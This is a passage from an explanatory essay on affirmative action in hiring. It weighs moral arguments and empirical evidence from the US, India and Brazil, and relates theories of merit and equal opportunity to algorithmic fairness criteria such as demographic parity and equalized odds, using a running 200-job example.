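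Unlike taxes, which spread the cost over many people, a hiring preference puts the loss on a few. Moving 20 jobs away from group A lowers a qualified A applicant's chance of being hired by only about seven percentage points. But once the decisions are made, 20 people have missed out on a job and everyone else in A has lost nothing. The US Supreme Court has been especially unwilling to let employers lay off workers by race, because a layoff takes away a job that a particular person already had.

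### Correcting a biased measure

An employer that cares only about ability can still have a reason to treat equal scores differently. In a lecture broadcast as WGBH's *Arguing Affirmative Action*, Michael Sandel presents the argument for colleges: they should still choose the most promising scholars, but a given test score means something different when it comes from a student with a poor education. The rule is:

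estimated ability = score + expected error in that applicant's score

This argument fits easily with selection by merit, because the applicants who gain have scores that are too low for their ability. It also sets no target for group B's share of the jobs. Correcting the error might move two jobs if it is small, or 40 if it is large.

The main difficulty is that group membership is a crude guide to the error in an applicant's score. Suppose poor schools lower the scores of half of B's applicants by eight points and don't affect the rest. A flat bonus of four points would leave the first half underrated by four points and the rest overrated by four. Sher made this objection in the 1970s. An employer could meet it by adjusting for each applicant's school, but would then no longer be preferring a group. Group membership itself matters only where it causes the error, for instance when interviewers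 mark applicants down for belonging to B.

Bad schooling can lower ability as well as scores. An applicant who never learned statistics may be bright, but she can't yet do a job that requires it. Adding points to her score would make the employer's prediction less accurate. Someone who wants to hire her anyway has to argue that she will catch up, or rely on one of the other arguments.

In the 1970s, American judges used preferences against more stubborn bias, ordering firms and public bodies, including AT&T and the Alabama Highway Patrol, to hire or promote set numbers of people from groups they had excluded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that judges feared milder orders would leave the discrimination in place. The aim was to make institutions change how they selected people, so who deserved the jobs was irrelevant. Such a preference should end once the institution selects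 fairly without it.

### Integration and the end of subordination

Anderson argues that racial segregation keeps Black Americans at a disadvantage, even where nobody now discriminates. She cites research from the 1990s showing that at least 60% of US employers often advertised jobs by word of mouth. In large cities, 58% of white-owned firms had no minority employees, while minorities made up at least three-quarters of the workforce at 89% of Black-owned firms. If a firm unfairly rejects a Black applicant from a segregated area, her neighbours may be left with no contact at the firm, whereas the neighbours of an unfairly rejected white applicant still know plenty of people with good jobs. Anderson therefore calls segregation a "multiplier" of discrimination.

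On this view, the people hired are partners in breaking down segregation, so it doesn't matter whether they personally suffered a wrong. They pass on information about vacancies, show others how to get on in mixed workplaces, and give colleagues a reason to drop stereotypes. An employer should choose those best able to do this, who will often be the better-educated members of the group, even though favoring them would seem a defect if the aim were compensation. Any organization that can reduce segregation may use such preferences, whether or not it caused any.

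The aim also limits the preference. Someone who fails at the job cannot change colleagues' minds, so Anderson allows employers to relax ordinary standards only at the margin and insists on the same performance standards after hiring. Employers must also hire more than a token number, because a lone member of a group stands out as its representative. She rejects a fixed expiry date for the preference but accepts periodic review. Applied to the 200 jobs, her argument would support hiring more than 30 people from B if 30 would be scattered and isolated, but it doesn't settle whether the employer should stop at 50 or 80.

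In "Groups and the Equal Protection Clause" (1976), the legal scholar Owen Fiss argued that the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection should forbid practices that worsen the position of a specially disadvantaged group. Such a group has its own identity, has long been at the bottom of society and has little political power. A hiring preference for Black Americans does not violate this principle, because white Americans who lose jobs to it do not become a subordinate caste. Because Fiss is concerned with a group's standing, the preference could in principle continue after workplaces had become mixed if the group remained poor and powerless. Critics object that this treats individuals according to their group's status, and a rejected applicant may reasonably ask why her prospects should depend on it.

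Stigma is a more practical objection. If colleagues know that an employer prefers members of B, they may doubt the ability of everyone from B, including those who would have got the job anyway. Anderson accepts that this can happen, but points out that people inclined to blame a group's low position on its abilities will also do so when they see hardly any of its members in good jobs. Whether preferences reduce stigma overall is an empirical question, and the answer probably depends on the size of the preference. If the employer hires people from B with much lower scores, its staff may see a real gap in performance, which would make the stereotype harder to dispel.

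### Diversity as a benefit to the institution

According to the diversity argument, a mixed group learns or works better, so an applicant's background can be a qualification. This became the standard defence of preferences in US university admissions after 1978, when Justice Powell accepted it and rejected the other reasons offered by the university in the case. An institution can use this argument without admitting a past wrong or compensating anyone for it. A firm might similarly argue that a mixed sales team will understand more of its customers.

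Universities' use of racial preferences has never fitted the diversity argument well. They applied these preferences in mathematics and engineering, where a range of opinions matters less, and they managed the share of Black and Hispanic students far more carefully than the share of farmers' children or jazz musicians. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that the universities of Michigan and Texas would have dropped their programmes if studies had found no educational benefit. Spelman, a historically Black women's college, had one white student among 2,097 in 2017. If racial diversity is essential to a good education, as many universities and companies have told the Supreme Court, then Spelman's graduates must be poorly educated, the encyclopedia notes, which few defenders of affirmative action believe.

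Anderson objects that a firm preferring members of B because a mixed team sells more would have the same reason to prefer members of A if a uniform team sold more. Someone who thinks exclusion is unjust will not want the case against it to depend on sales figures.

### Is there a right to be judged without regard to group?

If every applicant has a right to be judged without regard to race or caste, good results cannot justify a preference. The philosopher Carl Cohen held that using race to distribute benefits under the law is always wrong, however important the goal. Lisa Newton argued that preferences for women and Black Americans violate equal citizenship in the same way the old discrimination did.

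Ronald Dworkin argued in 1977 that a Californian medical school had not violated the rights of Allan Bakke, a white applicant it rejected while reserving 16 of its 100 places for minorities. In Dworkin's view, Bakke had no right to be judged on merit, because medical schools have never owed places to those with the highest marks and may consider which doctors society needs. Nor did he have a right to be judged as an individual, because every selection rule generalizes. A school that rejects everyone below a certain test score, for example, also turns away some people who would have made excellent doctors. Dworkin also denied that Bakke had a right not to lose out because of his race. He thought racial exclusion had been wrong because it expressed contempt for the people excluded, and nobody had rejected Bakke out of contempt for white people. Bakke did have a right to "treatment as an equal",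 meaning that the school must give his interests the same weight as anyone else's, but Dworkin thought it could do that and still reject him.

One objection to Dworkin's reasoning is that it could also justify discrimination. In the 1940s, a Texas law school that excluded Black students might have said that it was also serving society's needs, since law firms would not hire Black lawyers. Dworkin anticipated this objection and argued that such a calculation counts the firms' prejudices as ordinary needs, and so fails to treat Black applicants as equals. But prejudices are hard to separate from ordinary needs in practice. An employer that hires more people from B because customers from B prefer to deal with them is also relying on a preference about race.

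Another reply is that applicants can work to raise a test score but can't change their caste or race, so a preference gives some of them less say over their own prospects. Dworkin could answer that people don't choose their intelligence either. This weakens the reply but doesn't refute it, because most people can improve their scores somewhat.

Opponents of preference have found it difficult to justify an absolute right not to be judged by group. Cohen argues that equals should be treated equally, so employers and governments must not favour people for irrelevant physical traits. But whether a trait is relevant depends on the purpose. Age is relevant to a pension because the state wants to protect people who can no longer work, and race may be relevant to a programme that aims to integrate a profession. Alan Goldman, one of the more careful critics, defended a rule of hiring the most competent,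 but he based it on equality of opportunity and concluded that an employer may break it for a time if this will make opportunities more equal later. A presumption against judging people by group therefore has much better support than an absolute ban, and it puts the burden of proof on the employer.

### Ambedkar's argument from citizenship

India's reservations grew out of a different argument. B. R. Ambedkar, who later chaired the committee that drafted India's Constitution, belonged to the Mahars, one of the castes that other Hindus regarded as untouchable. In *Evidence Before the Southborough Committee on Franchise* (1919), a statement to a British committee on voting rights, he argued from what self-government requires and hardly mentioned debts for past wrongs.

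Ambedkar began by distinguishing the representation of opinions from the representation of persons. A Brahmin can speak for free trade just as well as a Muslim can, so elections might represent every economic interest while the same few communities filled every seat. He thought this was not popular government, even if the rulers governed well. He argued that people develop through the roles they take on, so when some people make the laws and others only vote, the lawmakers learn to be masters and the voters learn to be subjects.

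Ambedkar argued that people come to think alike by taking part in shared activities, and that untouchability prevented almost all contact between untouchables and other Hindus. He expected voters to choose candidates from their own community, so untouchables would never win a general election. Untouchables also had interests that nobody else could voice, such as using public roads and being treated with ordinary respect. He did not extend this argument to non-Brahmins in general. He thought they had no special interest in common, so he opposed separate seats for them and proposed easier voting qualifications instead.

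Ambedkar supported this with figures from three districts of the Bombay Presidency, where 4,600 of 85,739 Brahmins could vote (about one in 19), compared with 22 of 196,751 Mahars (about one in 8,900). The vote depended largely on property, and caste barred untouchables from most ways of acquiring it. Hindus would not buy from an untouchable trader, the police would not employ untouchables, and the army had stopped recruiting them because higher-caste soldiers refused to serve under them. Ambedkar said that closing off the routes to wealth and then demanding a property qualification added insult to injury. The same complaint applies to an employer that demands a degree from people whom universities have excluded.

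Untouchables made up about 8% of the Presidency's population, so he asked for eight seats in a council of 100, plus one for a member who would go on to the national legislature. He dismissed offers of one or two seats because so few members could neither pass a law nor stop one. He therefore based the number of seats on population and the need for real power, and he wanted that number to determine how widely the vote was extended, not the reverse. By this reasoning, special representation is needed as long as caste keeps people apart.

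Ambedkar's argument covers jobs as well as political representation because he considered representation and holding public office the two most important rights of a citizen. Ambedkar and Srinivasan's *Supplementary Memorandum on the Claims of the Depressed Classes for Special Representation*, presented at a conference in London in 1931, detailed the political representation they wanted. A joint proposal by minority delegates, reprinted in Ambedkar's collected writings as *Provisions for a settlement of the communal problem*, added demands for generous recruitment to the public service and access to the police and army.

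The argument is strongest for posts that carry public power. A judge or police officer helps to decide how castes live together, while a salesperson mostly does not, so the argument gives less support to reserving any of the 200 sales jobs. Another objection, which Ambedkar himself acknowledged in the case of Muslims, is that separate representation may sharpen the division it responds to. Anderson also treats isolation as the central evil. Both drew on the American philosopher John Dewey, who had taught Ambedkar at Columbia, and Ambedkar later described democracy as "a mode of associated living". But Anderson wants more mixing within institutions, while in 1919 Ambedkar wanted untouchables to elect their own representatives because he did not trust higher-caste voters to choose them.

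### What happens when preferences begin or end

Most of the good evidence comes from universities, and much of it tests the mismatch hypothesis, the idea that preferences harm the students they are meant to help by placing them in courses for which they are badly prepared. Richard Sander argued in 2004 that close to half of Black students at US law schools ended up in the bottom tenth of their class, and that the country would have more Black lawyers without affirmative action. Other researchers have disputed his methods ever since, partly because universities will not release the data needed to settle the matter.

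California provided a better test when Proposition 209 ended racial preferences at its public universities in 1998. In *Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility after California's Proposition 209* (2022), Zachary Bleemer followed everyone who applied to the University of California between 1994 and 2002, wherever they enrolled, and linked their applications to later wages. He compared the change in outcomes after the ban for Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants with the change for other applicants. The minority applicants moved to less selective colleges. Fewer of them graduated, contrary to what the mismatch hypothesis predicts, and the fall was largest among those with weaker academic records. Their average annual wages between the ages of 24 and 34 fell by about 5%, mostly because of losses among Hispanic applicants.

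Bleemer also found that the ban reduced the number of young minority Californians earning over $100,000 by at least 3%, according to a literature review by the UC Office of the President, the university's central administration. The same review reports Bleemer's finding that minority applicants had gained more from affirmative action than white and Asian applicants on the margin of admission had lost.

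*Affirmative action and university fit* (Arcidiacono and colleagues, 2014) seems to contradict this. Minority graduation rates within the University of California rose by 4.35 percentage points after the ban, and the economists attribute 18% of the rise, about 0.8 points, to students attending campuses that suited them better. But a university's graduation rate can rise because it turns away applicants who were less likely to finish. Bleemer's figures include those applicants, so they better show whether the ban helped minority students as a whole. Neither study rules out mismatch at particular campuses or among particular students.

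Indian colleges admit students with much larger gaps in exam scores, so mismatch should be easier to find there. In *Does Affirmative Action Work?*, Bagde, Epple and Taylor (2016) studied fixed quotas for disadvantaged castes and women at more than 200 engineering colleges. The quotas raised attendance, especially at the better colleges, and the economists found no sign that they harmed the students admitted. However, *Affirmative Action in Higher Education in India*, a study of the 2008 graduating class at one elite engineering college, found that students from the Scheduled Castes and Tribes fell further behind their classmates as the course went on. Those whom preferences had placed in the most selective subjects also later earned less than they would have in easier ones. The students' falling behind is also evidence that biased tests alone don't explain their low entrance scores, since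 students whom a test had merely underrated should have caught up.

*Affirmative Action in Education* (Bertrand, Hanna and Mullainathan, 2008) compares lower-caste applicants who only just got into Indian engineering colleges with the upper-caste applicants they displaced. The lower-caste students came from poorer families and earned more because of their admission, so the preference did not benefit only the group's elite. But admission would have raised the displaced applicants' earnings by nearly twice as much. Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how much more a given sum matters to a poorer person, which no earnings study can determine. The displaced applicants did not become more hostile to lower castes, which is some evidence against the worry that preferences cause resentment, but little evidence about stigma among classmates or employers.

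Brazilian research found that quotas can also hurt students who still get in. Machado, Reyes and Riehl (2023) studied an elite university in Rio de Janeiro that had reserved 45% of its places for Black and low-income students. Students who only just got in through the quotas earned 14% more early in their careers, though the gain shrank later, according to a summary by IZA, an economics institute. The university's highest-ranked students earned considerably less than such students had before the quotas. The economists think these students learned less and benefited less from the university's network of contacts. Reserving nearly half of an institution's places may therefore change the benefit of attending, which the quotas are meant to share.

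Benefits can also be uneven within a group. Bertrand and colleagues found that choosing by caste reduced the number of women entering engineering. *Affirmative action, education and gender* found that preferences for the Scheduled Castes raised literacy and school completion among men but not among women. This is a serious problem for preferences meant as compensation, since lower-caste women have at least as strong a claim as lower-caste men. One response is to have quotas for women too, as in the system Bagde and colleagues studied.

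These studies are strong evidence against the claim that beneficiaries usually lose, and they partly rebut the claim that only the well-off gain. They are less informative about jobs, because a university place is meant to improve the person who gets it, while an employer also needs the work done from the start. Evidence that gains exceed losses would not persuade Cohen, who thinks good results cannot justify the means.

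### Preference by class instead

Many critics of racial preference would rather favour people from poor families. They ask why a college should prefer the son of a Black neurosurgeon to the son of a white coal miner. Much of the disagreement over class is about the purpose of the preference. Choosing the neurosurgeon's son is hard to justify as compensation for disadvantage, but he may be the better choice if the aim is to integrate a profession racially, because he can help with that, unlike the miner's son.

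Preferring poor applicants usually helps a minority less than one might expect, even if its members are much poorer on average. Suppose 40 of the 100 qualified applicants in B are poor, and 60 of the 300 in A. Poverty is then twice as common in B, but 60% of the poor qualified applicants are from A. Research on Brazil's federal universities fits this. Zeidan, Almeida and colleagues reviewed it in *Racial and income-based affirmative action in higher education admissions* (2023) and found that racial quotas raised the share of Black students, while income quotas alone did not.

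There are also good arguments for preference by class. *Who Benefits from Tuition-Free, Top-Quality Universities?* (2023) compared applicants just above and just below the admission cut-off at a leading Brazilian university. Ten years later, admission had raised the earnings of low-income students by 26% but made little difference to those of high-income students, who presumably had other good options. If that holds elsewhere, giving a place to a poor student instead of an equally able rich one produces a larger total gain. *Income-Based Affirmative Action in College Admissions* (Brotherhood, Herskovic and Ramos, 2022) models the Brazilian economy and finds that the best income quota raises both welfare and output in the long run because it improves the pool of students, although it also distorts how much parents spend on their children's schooling.

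A selector can combine the two, as Brazil's federal universities do. Their racial quotas apply only to state-school pupils, so the son of a Black neurosurgeon does not qualify if he went to a private school. This largely removes the objection that the preference helps people who do not need it. It also excludes some of the applicants Anderson would most want to admit, because they are the best prepared to succeed.

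## Which fairness criteria follow from which view of merit and equality?

To decide whether to hire 170, 150 or 120 people from group A, an employer needs more than a belief in merit or in repairing disadvantage. It also has to decide how far to trust its data and which differences between applicants are their own doing. Computer scientists and economists have worked out which formula follows from each choice.

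### Trusting the data or assuming equality

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) divides a selection into three "spaces". The construct space contains the qualities the selector cares about, such as knowledge of the job. The observed space contains what the selector can measure, such as years of experience. The decision space contains the outcomes. Nobody can see the construct space, so any claim that a selection is fair relies on an assumption about that space.

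One possible assumption is "what you see is what you get". For every two applicants p and q, it says that:

|true difference between p and q − measured difference between p and q| ≤ ε

where ε is a small number such as 0.01. An employer that accepts this can treat people with similar measurements similarly. Friedler and colleagues prove that it will then also treat people with similar true qualities similarly.

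The rival assumption is "we're all equal", meaning that true qualities have nearly the same distribution in every group. Any large gap in scores must then come from the measurement. Friedler and colleagues call this structural bias, which they define as more distortion between groups than within them. They cite research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, a US college admissions test, work differently for African American students. A selector who accepts this assumption should give each group similar results, as demographic parity requires.

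Each method does harm if the employer's assumption is wrong. If the groups differ in ability, equal hiring rates give members of the more able group worse results than their abilities warrant. If the measurement created the gap, hiring by score carries that bias into the hiring decisions. Real differences and biased measurement can also occur together, and then both methods give unfair results.

The running example has so far stipulated that 300 applicants from A and 100 from B are qualified. Suppose instead that these figures come from a test, that the test is accurate for A, and that the same share of each group is actually qualified. Then half of B, or 200 people, could do the job, and the test has missed 100 of them. With 500 qualified applicants for 200 jobs, equal opportunity requires the employer to hire 40% of the qualified people in each group, which means 120 from A and 80 from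 B. Demographic parity requires the same split, although the two criteria differed by 30 jobs when the employer accepted the original figures.

"We're all equal" has a second reading. Someone may accept that the groups differ today but want selectors to treat them as equal, because the difference comes from things applicants did not control, such as neighbourhood schools. The mathematics is the same for both readings, but a better test could refute only the first, because the second is a moral position. The second may also cost the employer some sales, since it applies even if the test has overlooked no good applicants.

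*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) argues that individual fairness and group criteria can each express either trust in the data or suspicion that the data are biased. It concludes that the real disagreement is between these two assumptions, although researchers often present the two kinds of measure as rivals. An employer that trusts the data could measure similarity by raw scores, or it could use calibration, a group criterion that allows different results where base rates differ. An employer that suspects bias could correct the similarity measure for each group's disadvantage.

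### Roemer's equality of opportunity

The economist John Roemer built a general model on the idea that people should not be held responsible for what they did not control. *Equality of opportunity* (Roemer, 2002) divides the causes of success into circumstances, effort and policy. Circumstances are the causes for which society does not want to hold a person responsible, such as her parents' education, and effort covers those for which it does hold her responsible. People with the same circumstances form a "type".

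Average effort differs between types. Children of poor parents, for example, may leave school earlier on average, and Roemer counts that average as one of their circumstances. He therefore measures a person's effort by her rank within her own type. Suppose effort is spread evenly from 1 to 2 in an advantaged type, and from 0.25 to 1.25 in a disadvantaged one. Someone with an effort of 1.25 ranks at the top of the disadvantaged type, but would rank only a quarter of the way up the advantaged one.

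Let v(t, π, φ) be the outcome for a person at rank π of type t under policy φ. Roemer's usual proposal is to choose the policy that maximizes:

∫ min over t of v(t, π, φ) dπ, with π running from 0 to 1

The calculation has three steps:

1. Take the people at one rank, such as the 80th percentile of each type, and find the type that does worst.
2. Do the same at every rank and average the results.
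3. Choose the policy with the highest average.

The minimum in the formula works against inequality between types. The average leaves room for inequality between people who made different efforts.

For the 200 jobs, let the types be groups A and B, and let the outcome be 1 for a person who gets a job and 0 otherwise. Suppose the employer always takes the highest-ranked people in each group. If it hires in order of score, it takes the top 28.3% of A and the top 7.5% of B. Members of both groups get jobs only in the top 7.5% of ranks, so the minimum is 1 there and 0 elsewhere, and the average is 0.075.

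| Outcome (A/B) | Share of A hired | Share of B hired | Roemer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170/30 | top 28.3% | top 7.5% | 0.075 |
| 150/50 | top 25% | top 12.5% | 0.125 |
| 120/80 | top 20% | top 20% | 0.2 |
| 100/100 | top 16.7% | top 25% | 0.167 |

No policy can do better than 0.2, because there are only 200 jobs for 1,000 people. The best policy under Roemer's formula is therefore to hire the top fifth of each group, which satisfies demographic parity.

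A lottery among all 1,000 applicants also gets 0.2, since it gives people at every rank of both groups the same 20% chance. The formula equalizes the groups' prospects at each rank but doesn't require better applicants to do better. An employer who wants that also needs Roemer's assumption that more effort leads to a better outcome. The lottery would be the best option under the rule Roemer labels Rawlsian, which maximizes the prospects of the worst-off individual. A utilitarian rule that added up everyone's chances would rank all the options equally, because each fills 200 jobs.

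The model includes only the people competing for a position, not those who depend on their work. Roemer, in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, accepts that both groups matter. He thinks medical schools should weigh opportunity as well as merit, but that the final examinations for surgeons should test merit alone, because surgeons' work affects patients immediately. Sales work is less dangerous, but it also affects customers directly, so an employer could use the same reasoning to resist the 120/80 result.

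### From theories of opportunity to fairness criteria

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, used a similar split to work out which moral view each criterion assumes. They compare a, the benefit a person actually gets, with d, the benefit she should get given only the things for which she is accountable. The difference is her advantage:

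u = a − d

On the version of equality of opportunity that they take from Rawls, people with the same d should have the same prospects of advantage, whatever their group:

P(u | d, A) = P(u | d, B)

Here a is 1 for people who get the job and 0 for everyone else. The fairness criterion depends on what the employer substitutes for d.

- If everyone is equally deserving, so that d = 1 for all, then u is 0 for each person hired and −1 for each person rejected. Equal prospects of u mean equal hiring rates, which is demographic parity.
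- If d = 1 for qualified people and 0 for unqualified people, the hiring rate must be equal among the qualified and also among the unqualified. This is equalized odds. Applied to qualified people alone, it is equal opportunity.

Equalized odds relies on the moral claim that everyone with the same true outcome is equally deserving. Heidari and colleagues warn that this claim is often doubtful because the outcomes may result from past injustice.

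Predictive parity needs a different theory, luck egalitarianism, which aims to remove the effects of bad luck. Heidari and colleagues model it as Roemer does, by comparing ranks within groups. They also have to let d be the prediction and a the true outcome. In their example, an online course predicts whether each student would pass a hard oral exam, and a student who fails the exam must wait a year to retake it. The prediction depends on how she has studied, so it is plausible to hold her responsible for it, and she benefits from passing the exam, not from the prediction.

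Hiring does not fit this pattern, because the employer chooses applicants on the basis of the prediction. The proof also gives everyone with the same prediction the same rank. When the employer in the running example shortlisted half of A and a quarter of B, someone at the 60th percentile of A made the list and someone at the 60th percentile of B did not, although Roemer would say the two had tried equally hard. The mapping is therefore much more convincing for demographic parity and equalized odds than for predictive parity.

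Equalized odds treats people with the same true outcome as equally deserving, while predictive parity treats people with the same prediction as equally deserving. Impossibility theorems show that a selector generally can't satisfy both criteria. But Heidari and colleagues argue that at most one of these claims about desert is usually right in a given case, so a selector often has no moral reason to want both criteria. Drink-driving law, for instance, punishes drivers for the risk they create, and does so equally whether or not they crash.

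Less demanding theories put fewer limits on an employer. A libertarian would let it use any algorithm, and "careers open to talents" allows any that ignores group membership. Combining these theories with Roemer's gives the following results for the 200 jobs:

| What applicants answer for | Rule | Jobs (A/B) |
|---|---|---|
| Their whole score | Score order | 170/30 |
| Whether they are qualified | Equal opportunity | 150/50 |
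| Their rank within their group | Top fifth of each group | 120/80 |
| Nothing | Lottery among all applicants | 120/80 on average |

The last two rules satisfy demographic parity for opposite reasons. One rewards people for doing well in their circumstances, while the other rewards nobody and would on average fill 120 of the 200 jobs with unqualified people. An auditor who checked only the hiring rates could not tell them apart. None of these theories supports quantitative parity here, because if each group gets 100 jobs, some people from B are hired while people at the same rank in A are not. A defender of equal numbers has to argue from what the groups need rather than what applicants deserve, as supporters of equal recruitment to Northern Ireland's police did.

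### Two algorithms that reward merit

Some computer scientists have written merit directly into their definitions. Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, studied selectors who learn as they go. In each round one applicant arrives from each of several groups, the employer picks one, and it finds out how well that person does but learns nothing about the others. The employer is fair if, with high probability, the following holds in every round for every two applicants i and j:

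P(employer picks i) > P(employer picks j) only if i is better than j

The best possible policy satisfies this condition because it always picks the best applicant, but learning that policy fairly is harder. An ordinary learning algorithm sometimes favours an applicant it knows little about in order to find out more, even though that applicant may be worse than the others. Joseph and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by computing a range for each applicant's quality and choosing at random among those it cannot yet separate from the best. If the ranges are 0.75 to 0.85, 0.68 to 0.78 and 0.55 to 0.65, it chooses between the first two applicants with equal probability and excludes the third.

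This caution slows learning. In the simplest case, where each of k groups has a fixed average quality, an ordinary algorithm starts to do well after a number of rounds proportional to k. Joseph and colleagues prove that a fair one needs a number proportional to k³. For ten groups, ignoring constants, that means 1,000 rounds instead of 10. The slowdown is far worse in some harder problems. A follow-up, *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016), considers a company that can choose any number of people from one mixed pool.

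Joseph and colleagues' definition lets the employer take group membership into account. The same test score may predict lower performance for wealthy applicants who had tutors, so the algorithm learns a separate formula for each group. It then compares everyone's expected performance on a single scale. The definition does not require equal results for groups. If the scores in the running example are accurate, the employer hires 170 people from A and 30 from B.

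*Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* (Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues, 2022) replaces the single scale with rank inside each group. An applicant of quality q has rank F(q), the share of their own group whose quality is no higher than q. The employer must pick the applicant with the highest F. If one applicant arrives at random from each of K groups, each group's applicant is chosen 1/K of the time, because a tenth of every group is in that group's top tenth, whatever the group's average quality. Applied to all 1,000 applicants at once, the rule selects the top fifth of each group, or 120 and 80.

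Both definitions are meant to reward merit, but they give 50 of the 200 jobs to different people. Someone at the 75th percentile of A gets a job only under the first definition, and someone at the 85th percentile of B only under the second. Roemer's model can produce both results. If the employer treats all the applicants as one type, the top fifth is the 200 best scorers, but if it treats A and B as separate types, it must take the top fifth of each.

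Grazzi and colleagues give two reasons for comparing people within groups, and the first is much easier to accept. Citation counts vary so much between academic fields that nobody can sensibly compare a historian's with a biologist's, so even a strict meritocrat should compare each of them with colleagues in the same field. The second reason is that members of some groups acquired fewer skills because they had less money. An employer could still compare all applicants by their sales, so comparing them only within their groups requires the moral claim that applicants should not be held responsible for their group's lower average.

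### Does fairness require any statistical criterion?

The philosopher Brian Hedden doubts that most of these criteria are requirements of fairness. His *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) considers eleven, including demographic parity, equal error rates and equal predictive values. He argues that a plainly fair algorithm can violate all of them at once except calibration, even when the groups have equal base rates.

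His example concerns people who each hold a biased coin. An algorithm predicts whether each coin will land heads. Suppose every coin carries a label with its true chance of heads, and the algorithm predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. Room A has five people with 80% coins and 15 with 40% coins. Room B has ten people with 60% coins and ten with 40% coins. On average ten coins land heads in each room, so the base rates are equal. The expected results still differ:

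| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People predicted to get heads | 25% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 60% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 60% |

The algorithm uses the only relevant information, applies it identically in both rooms, and predicts as well as anyone could. It seems absurd to call it unfair to the people in either room. The differences arise because the rooms contain different mixtures of coins. The algorithm is still calibrated, since coins with a 40% chance of heads land heads 40% of the time in both rooms.

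Hedden's conclusion covers only whether a prediction is unfair to people because of their group. He accepts that someone can use a fair prediction to make an unfair decision. He also allows that breaking one of the criteria can be evidence of unfairness, so an employer with very different error rates for A and B would still need to explain the difference.

Critics of Hedden argue, in a summary of their paper on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website, that his reasoning does not apply to most automated decision systems in use today. They agree that the criteria are not necessary for every system, but think they may be necessary for some of the most widely used ones. Hedden's coin example could mislead when applied to hiring. Each coin's label gives its true chance, so the example builds in "what you see is what you get", whereas a hiring model has only estimates, which may be less accurate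 for one group. The coins are also unaffected by past mistreatment, and the people holding them gain or lose nothing from the prediction.

The special status of calibration can also be disputed. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary hiring we don't think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias. That is debatable, because if women hired with a given interview mark consistently outperformed men with the same mark, many people would suspect that the interviewers had marked women too harshly. But calibration does not guarantee fairness. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) describes a hypothetical case in which two groups reoffend equally often, but the police arrest members of one more often for the same crimes. A risk score could be perfectly calibrated to the arrest records and still overstate how dangerous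 that group is.

### Where circumstance ends and effort begins

Except on the libertarian view, the choice between these rules depends on which causes of her score an applicant should be held responsible for. Wang, Sridhar and Blei (2019) express two answers as counterfactual questions in *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions*. An employer or university can ask whether an applicant would get the same decision if she were a man with the same test score. It can also ask this about the score she would have had as a man. The second criterion treats any effect of sex on the score as a circumstance for which she isn't responsible. Wang and colleagues regard it as the formula for affirmative action, and in their model it implies demographic parity.

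In a test of both formulas on simulated admissions data, an ordinary model gave a woman with a score of 85 a 67% chance of admission and a man with the same score 84%. The first formula gave each of them 77%. The second gave the woman 78% and the man 76%. This preference for the woman is small because being female lowered an applicant's score by only about two points out of 100 in the simulation. With real applicants, someone has to estimate that number, and a larger estimate means a larger preference. No decision can satisfy both formulas if group membership affects scores.

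Bothmann and colleagues similarly propose training models on data that approximate a fictitious world where protected attributes have no causal effects. They concede that an attribute such as ethnicity is only one of many causes of a person's education, so society still has to decide which consequences to remove.

Philosophers have proposed principles for deciding what people should be held responsible for. Roemer and Trannoy (2014) explain in *Equality of opportunity* that Ronald Dworkin held people responsible for their preferences but not for their resources, including talents and family background. In his view, someone with an expensive taste has no claim to extra help unless the taste is a compulsion she would rather not have. Roemer objects that upbringing shapes preferences too. For example, an applicant who never wanted to go to college may come from a family in which nobody had gone.

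In practice, economists list the circumstances they can measure and count everything else as effort. Roemer calls this a politically conservative choice because it holds people responsible for every disadvantage missing from the list. Adding one circumstance can reverse a conclusion. He and his colleagues estimated the tax rates that would equalize opportunities for income in several countries. With parents' education as the only circumstance, the best marginal rate for the Netherlands was about 47%, so the actual rate of about 53% was too high. When they added measured intelligence, the best rate rose to 70%.

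The choice of circumstances matters just as much for the dispute over preference by class or by race. Roemer and the economist Julian Betts calculated how the United States should have divided school spending in the late 1960s to equalize young men's opportunities to earn. With average spending of $2,500 per pupil and parents' education as the only circumstance, they arrived at $5,360 for each boy with the least-educated parents and $1,110 for each with the best-educated. This would hardly have changed racial inequality, reducing Black men's share of the lowest-paid fifth only from 38.1% to 35.3%. Counting race as well led to far more spending on Black pupils, at a cost of about 2% of average wages.

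Age raises the same problem. In his later essay, Roemer argues that children are not responsible for what they do before some age of consent, perhaps 16, so everything in a person's life up to then is circumstance. An employer that accepted this could not credit an applicant for school marks earned at 15. It would have to compare her with people whose circumstances at 16 were similar to hers, and much of what now looks like merit in a hiring model would no longer affect the ranking.

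Roemer thinks each society, rather than an economist, should decide what counts as a circumstance and what counts as a choice. His planner adopts the society's list of circumstances, so two countries could use the same formula and get different hiring rules. A country that regards schooling as a matter of luck has a reason to hire 120 and 80, while one that regards it as the result of choices has a reason to hire 170 and 30. The method works less well where citizens disagree about what people control, because the planner then has no single list to adopt.

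## How is affirmative action written into a selection algorithm?

Hiring in order of score gives group B 30 of the 200 jobs. An employer that wants to hire more people from B can add points to their scores, set a lower cut-off for them, require a minimum number from B by each position in the ranking, or reserve jobs for them. In their usual forms, all four methods keep the order of scores within each group, so they select the same people for any given number of hires from B. They differ in what the employer fixes in advance and what depends on the applicants' scores. Some countries forbid some of these methods.

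### Bonus points and separate cut-offs

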